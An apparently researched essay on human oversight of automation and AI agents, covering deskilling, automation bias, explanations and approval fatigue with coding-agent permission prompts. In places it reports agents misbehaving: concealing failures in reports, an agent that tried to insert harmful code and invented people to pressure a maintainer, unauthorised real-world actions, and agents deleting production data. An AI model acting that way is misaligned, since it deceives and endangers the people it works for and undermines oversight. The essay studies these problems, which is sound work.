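Noticing a problem is only useful if the overseer can then deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this harder. Designers automate what they can and usually leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails, but taking over requires skills that the operator no longer uses.

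Bainbridge distinguished long-term skill from knowledge of the present situation. Manual skill fades without practice, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who was once an expert may therefore be clumsy when taking over from the machine. The situation will probably also be unusual, since the machine would have handled an ordinary one.

Even an operator who has kept their skill needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

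Bainbridge argued that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of overseers can be misleadingly good, because they learned the job by doing it manually and their successors will lack that experience.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, worrying that people who use them for unfamiliar work may never acquire the skills needed to judge it. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they leave developers knowing less about the code when something breaks.

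The most discussed test of whether AI erodes skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked how doctors' performance changes on days when they don't have this help.

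Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor worked with AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

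Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would be closer to a change of habit than a loss of ability.

The doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the extra workload could explain the lower detection rate. Doctors see less when they hurry. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera,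 when they do most of their looking.

Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, though the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't cover. Detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates, which is what would happen if the few months beforehand had been unusually good at those centres.

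In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues infer that AI may look good in trials partly because using it makes doctors worse when they work without it. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

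| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The trial was large enough to show that a fall as big as Poland's was unlikely. The odds of finding an adenoma in Poland fell to 0.69 of their earlier level, while the 95% confidence intervals for the same ratio in Norway ran from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and from 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced ones. However, the inexperienced doctors were gaining practice over nearly two years, which could have hidden some loss, and several did few examinations in the last phase.

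The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. This is only partly reassuring for overseers, who usually have to take over from a system that is still in regular use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

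### What helps, and by how much

Experiments have shown from the start that breaks help people stay attentive. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the fall in detection and the slowing of reactions.

Feedback helped Mackworth's volunteers too, but it can make performance worse when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in studies where people learned after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing.

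Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the methods Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later set of seven experiments raised detection. Inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback helped them find more targets, but it also increased false alarms.

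Becker and colleagues scattered known targets through the task instead and told people after each one whether they had found it. In an experiment with 32 people searching for letters, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, cutting misses by about a quarter, without a significant rise in false alarms.

The benefit was narrow. In another of their experiments, people searched for two different letters, and when all the planted targets were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the targets they had been finding and did not examine more of the picture, which may explain the result. If reviewing AI agents' work is similar, planting examples of deleted files might not help a reviewer notice a leaked password.

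It also takes a lot of planted targets. In a separate experiment with only one kind of target, Becker and colleagues mixed 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary pictures, raising the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% when only two actions in 1,000 are harmful, a company would have to plant about 330 harmful actions for every 1,000 real ones. A smaller number might still help, but these experiments don't show how much. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people examine each scan.

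Varying the automation's reliability reduced complacency the most. People went from catching roughly a third of the malfunctions the automation missed to catching roughly four-fifths. The combined system would still not be much safer, because the variable automation was also worse on average. It caught about 72% of malfunctions by itself, compared with 87.5% for the better of the constant systems. If people caught a third of what the better system missed, people and automation together would stop about 92% of malfunctions. With variable automation the total would be about 94%, and people would have far more to do.

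Giving the task back to people for a while can improve their monitoring without making the automation worse. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a similar simulator. After 40 minutes with automation, volunteers took over the engine gauges for ten minutes and then handed them back. They caught significantly more of the automation's failures afterwards than they had before.

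Manual work is also the usual proposal for preserving skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was unsafe. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that employers require regular practice without AI, as airlines do with flying by hand. The Polish study suggests that this may not be enough, because its doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period and their unaided detection rate still fell.

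## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Even an alert, skilled reviewer who examines a case closely can approve a wrong recommendation. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing about a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. An accountant makes an error of omission by paying a fraudulent invoice that the software failed to flag, and an error of commission by rejecting a genuine invoice that the software called fraudulent.

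### Missing alerts and bad advice

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both errors. Aviation Today (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, and half of them had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this half that the computer could make mistakes but that the instruments were always right.

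The computer gave no advice on six of 100 events and wrong advice on another six. When it gave none, students using it missed 41% of the events, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA with the same error rates, adds that only one student resisted all six wrong prompts and that 23% followed every one.

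These students underestimated the computer, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. With its help, they responded correctly to about 89% of all events, compared with 84% for the students without it. But at the six events where the computer was silent, they missed more than 13 times as many as the other group. An employer who looked only at the totals would see that monitoring had improved and overlook these misses.

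Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, though they could have checked five other indicators of fire. Afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, probably because a recommendation on the screen reminds people of the training and a missing alert does not. Two-person crews made both errors as often as people working alone, so adding a second reviewer does not necessarily add a second independent check. People tend to make less effort when they share a task, and Skitka suggested that they may do the same with a computer because they treat it as a teammate.

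### Why it is easier to agree

Some reviewers accept wrong recommendations because they never check the evidence. Others look at the evidence without taking it in, or notice that it conflicts with the recommendation but explain the conflict away. Requiring reviewers to open the relevant file would help only those who had not looked.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, can also lead reviewers to accept wrong recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that if an AI mentions an irregular border, a person looking at a picture of an ambiguous mole may start to see one.

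Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. Approval may take one click, while an override may require the reviewer to work out the right answer, write a justification and defend it to a manager. Some people judge a case correctly but still follow the AI when they have to act. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast scans alongside an AI's estimate of the risk. In 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the trainees had put the scan in the right category, they still changed their recommendation for the patient's care to fit the AI's estimate. Better training in reading scans would not have helped in those cases, because the trainees had already read the scans correctly.

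Some reviewers see only the evidence the system gives them. If an accountant approves a supplier based only on an agent's report that it has verified the supplier, the approval adds no protection. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents can give reasons that don't reflect what drove their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. To check the agent, the accountant needs a source that the agent did not write, such as the supplier's bank details from an earlier contract.

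Even when reviewers have independent evidence, deferring to the system may be the best policy on average. In-Mind gives the example of an imaginary DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while human doctors diagnose 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and DocBot and the doctor make mistakes independently, they would disagree about 26 cases in 100, and DocBot would be right in 18 of those. A doctor who overruled DocBot at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on DocBot, the doctor has to recognise the eight cases where it is wrong without overruling it in too many of the other 18, and a general feeling of confidence is not enough for that.

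### How much experience helps

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast scans. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

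| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the difference between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice, because good advice probably raised accuracy in the other cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, because the researchers simulated the AI.

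*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later study, isolated the effect of bad advice by having the same nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI had wrongly marked some of the scans as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment can't show that very experienced readers are immune to wrong advice.

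In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback was also followed by a larger loss of accuracy among radiography students (9.6%) than among qualified radiographers (4.3%). Experience in the subject seems to give some protection, though the mammography results show that this protection can fail badly.

Reviewers who have been trained in AI can still accept wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested doctors who had completed a course on AI. NEJM Clinician reports that the course took 20 hours and that the 44 doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. About 70% did. Doctors given suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions.

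### Overseeing an AI that discriminates

A reviewer can also let an AI's bias through while rejecting much of its advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 consecutive choices between two applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

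About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women over men, those with the fair AI favoured neither, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

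Yet the professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI's overall grades put one applicant two points ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The researchers paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants did, and most would have earned more by following the AI more often. The payments were only a few euros, so people with a job or a large loan at stake might behave differently.

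A weak influence can change the overall result if it always pushes the same way. Suppose a manager would pick the man in 48 of 100 pairs of comparable male and female candidates, and an AI changes the manager's mind in five of the others. The manager now picks the man 53 times. The manager has rejected plenty of the AI's recommendations and may have a plausible reason for each choice, so someone who reviewed the decisions one at a time could easily miss that the total now favours men.

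The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with an AI as without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know more about when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would let a manager see the 53 choices together.

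### When people make an AI less accurate

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of experiments on people working with AI. In-Mind cites it, among other research, as evidence that human involvement tends to make an AI's decisions less accurate. When the AI is better than the people, the two together may be slightly more accurate than the people alone, but they are rarely more accurate than the AI alone.

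This is a good reason not to assume that adding a reviewer will make an accurate system more accurate, but it does not mean that removing the reviewer would make the system safer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish "synergy", where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, from the less demanding goal of error detection. Oversight can detect dangerous errors without achieving synergy.

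In a hypothetical example, an AI handles 1,000 payments and gets 20 wrong. Nineteen of the mistakes cost $10 each, and the other is a $50,000 fraud. A reviewer stops the fraud but wrongly changes five correct payments, at $10 each. There are now 24 mistakes instead of 20, so accuracy falls from 98% to 97.6%, but losses fall from $50,190 to $240. If the reviewer had missed the fraud, the five wrong changes would only have added $50 to the losses, so the case for human review depends on which errors the reviewer catches.

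### Do explanations help?

Many designers hope that an AI's explanation will help people spot its mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested this with 623 members of the public, who each judged whether the skin marks in 12 pictures were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The table shows how much the AI's advice raised or lowered people's accuracy, in percentage points.

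| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the AI | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped people most when the AI was right also harmed them most when it was wrong. Written explanations had the largest overall benefit, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same, written explanations would do better on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A company that tested only average accuracy could therefore choose the type of explanation that made its reviewers worst at catching errors.

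Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a picture. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of resilience. But without AI the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a standard answer with little or no explanation.

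When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the version with step-by-step reasoning 30.4% of the time and the standard version 30.6% of the time. These figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' argument that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The step-by-step version was more accurate, with 80% of its diagnoses correct compared with 75%, and radiologists were somewhat more likely to accept it when it was right.

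Radiologists did much worse with another format. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, they followed its wrong first choice 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. A list of five may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and only a few in each.

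Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the standard ones. At 250 words a minute, the longer answers add half a minute of reading to each case, and checking the reasoning takes additional time.

### Warnings, commitment and delay

In the melanoma experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence score still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong. A score could help if it showed reviewers which cases to doubt. A more elaborate signal did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors assessed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors.

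Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of its answer for each patient. The rating averaged the judgements of three AI models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two additions separately, so it's unclear which one helped. The rating gave doctors information that did not come from ChatGPT, but it required running three more models. It could also be green for a wrong answer if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

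An employer can try to prevent anchoring by making reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues compared this order with showing the AI's answer first and found no significant difference in final accuracy, for either the public or doctors. They also counted the people who were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. Among the public, this group was 8.4 percentage points larger when the AI's answer came first, though not significantly so. Among doctors who saw written explanations, it was 19 points larger. This measure is crude because each person saw only two or three wrong AI answers.

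Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came early but had little effect once the doctors had formed a view. A reviewer who works out every answer independently also saves no time by having the AI, which is easier to justify for a few serious decisions than for hundreds of routine ones.

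A forced delay is simpler, since the system only has to disable the "approve" button for a while. The case for it is weaker, because waiting gives a reviewer more time but no new evidence. In the experiments on rare targets, making people wait before they answered was among the methods that did not improve detection.

Delays also make requests wait much longer when a reviewer is busy. In the earlier queueing example, adding 30 seconds to every three-minute review would raise the average wait at 16 requests an hour from 12 minutes to 49. The delay would add no time if the reviewer used it to read the request, but a reviewer who was already reading carefully wouldn't need it.

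### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's human maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer recognised the danger and refused.

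The maintainer had several advantages over the reviewers in the experiments. The maintainer could inspect the code itself instead of relying on the agent's description of it. The change needed approval to enter the project, so refusing was enough to stop it. The proposal also came from an outsider, whereas most reviewers check a system that their employer has chosen and that has usually been right before.

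AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, and it credits human judgement and good security practice with stopping the worst outcomes. But it warns that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. An agent can also keep trying. If a reviewer had a 95% chance of refusing each harmful change, independently of the others, they would have only about a 36% chance of refusing 20 in a row.

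## How people respond when AI agents ask permission

The maintainer who refused the harmful code was judging a stranger's proposal, whereas people who use AI agents judge requests from a tool they chose to work with. They sometimes get hundreds of requests in a session, nearly all of them harmless, and many people end up approving them by habit. Developers and researchers call this approval fatigue.

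### What a permission prompt does

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent can read and search the project's files without asking. In manual mode, the default for everyone until August 2026, it stops before changing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and shows the programmer what it is about to do.

The programmer can approve the command once, approve it and choose "don't ask again", or refuse. After a single approval, the agent asks again before the next command, whereas "don't ask again" lets it run later commands of the same kind without asking. If the programmer refuses, the agent doesn't run that command, but it may try another way of doing the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, recommends that tools let people specify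 whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

A standing permission rule can be much broader than the command that led to it. A rule for one code-formatting tool is narrow, but a rule for every command that starts with "python" lets the agent run any program it writes in Python. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and nearly as broad rules, such as the one for Python, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

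A permission prompt may not reveal what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper also examines 290 user reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these incidents and uninformative prompts to 31. Because every report involves damage, the reports can't show how often either problem causes harm.

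A permission prompt shows the person the proposed action, and the agent waits for an answer. In the earlier formula, the chance that a harmful action reaches the person and the chance that a refusal stops it in time are therefore both close to 1. Stopping a harmful action then depends almost entirely on the person noticing the danger.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested how often people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

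Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code's "auto mode", a model that checks the agent's actions in place of a person. It blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
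|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated reviewer raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the reviewer missed. They refused 5% of these (6 of 116), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the two checks were independent, a difference that large would arise less than once in 100 such experiments. The likely explanation is that some commands were harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous. Independence would not have helped much here. If the testers had refused 13.6% of the commands the reviewer missed, they would have caught about 16 instead of 6, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%.

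Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue and resembles the vigilance decrement. But testers who approve without reading also get through prompts faster, so they may have made up more of the group that reached 50. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. Fatigue from the session can't explain those approvals, although some testers may already have been in the habit of approving without reading.

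With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points either way, but it is much less clear whether the figure applies to real work. The testers were not protecting their own code or their employer's customers, so a dangerous command would not have harmed them. A developer might read a command more carefully if it could delete their own project. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish the task.

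Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells the agent, which can work for longer without interruption in auto mode, and it published the experiment in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The post does not include the number of harmless commands that the testers or the reviewer stopped in the experiment, so the comparison leaves out false alarms.

### When people catch more

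People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

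One group approved or refused every action, and a second group had an automated reviewer. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The group with standing rules wrote 140 rules, four per person, so it had 35 members. They faced 245 overreach actions in total and let 148 through, blocking about 40%. Yan reports that the group approving each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, or about 60%. The automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than the standing rules did, or about 54%.

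The people in Yan's study who approved each action caught more than four times the share of bad actions that Anthropic's testers did, but their task was easier. Seven of their 18 requests were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Yan's participants had also just practised judging examples of each kind of action, and the simulated day was too short to tire them much.

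Standing rules did worst because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which sent most of the overreach back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. People who had written rules also approved more overreach when asked about it. The reason is unclear, but they may have assumed that the rules had already dealt with the worst actions.

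### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic says the 97% rate suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer who refused only harmful requests would approve 99.9%. Judging the reviewers requires knowing how much more often they refuse harmful requests than harmless ones, so the planted command is more informative. The approval rate also excludes every action that a standing permission allowed without a prompt.

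The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which is good evidence that they don't click "yes" to everything. Anthropic says that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. Similarly, in a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom coding agents have, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened.

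But the two rejection rates measure different things. People may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and doing so wastes little effort because the work has not started. A command usually carries out something they have already agreed to. Rejecting only 3% of commands could therefore be appropriate, even if it is also appropriate to reject 39% of plans.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

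These users were doing real work, which answers one objection to the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if it did not prevent any harm.

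Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. Its earlier post says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August post still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Some people who stop approving each action may be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

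Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (being in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (being on the loop).

The increase in interruptions may have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action. Someone who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it.

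Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had enough help to continue by themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

Interviews with developers suggest that people may not watch agents closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on mid-2025 interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers never actively followed an agent's reasoning as it worked, and they only skimmed its activity when they looked. Some suspected trouble only when an agent ran for unusually long. Instead of watching closely, they set limits beforehand, worked out plans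 with the agent and reviewed the finished work.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers didn't need to watch much because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers might need to watch more when an agent works for hours. Reviewing the finished work was also a weaker check when the developer was new to the programming language. One developer had released a feature in a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

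Anthropic uses the February study to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It says regulators should focus on whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. The planted-command experiment supports Anthropic's doubt about approvals, since people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. But the February study doesn't show that monitoring works better, because it counted interruptions and not the harmful actions they prevented. People can save hours of misdirected work by interrupting an agent, but they may not have time to read a command that deletes a database before it finishes.

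### Checking the code but not the actions

Independent studies describe developers who are careful about some things and not others. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. The developers controlled their agents through planning and active supervision, and gave them only a few tasks at a time. These habits seem hard to reconcile with people approving dangerous commands by reflex.

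A later survey offers a way to reconcile them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly different from the 67% among the rest. A developer can therefore review code carefully but still approve the commands an agent runs while writing it without close review. Reviewing the code later won't reveal that one of those commands copied a password to another computer.

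Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review is often reasonable. But 21% of developers often approved without close review when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files, and 36% did so when it asked to use the internet or outside services.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish which came first, so it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Still, it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people review actions more closely.

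Developers who gave agents more freedom did not compensate with closer checks or more safeguards. But developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to wave through several of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and that prompts could similarly preview what a command will change.

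The survey relies on self-reports, and people may not know how closely they review what they approve. In a small preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often failed to evaluate an agent's work properly without realizing it. The true share who approve without close review could therefore be higher than 64%.

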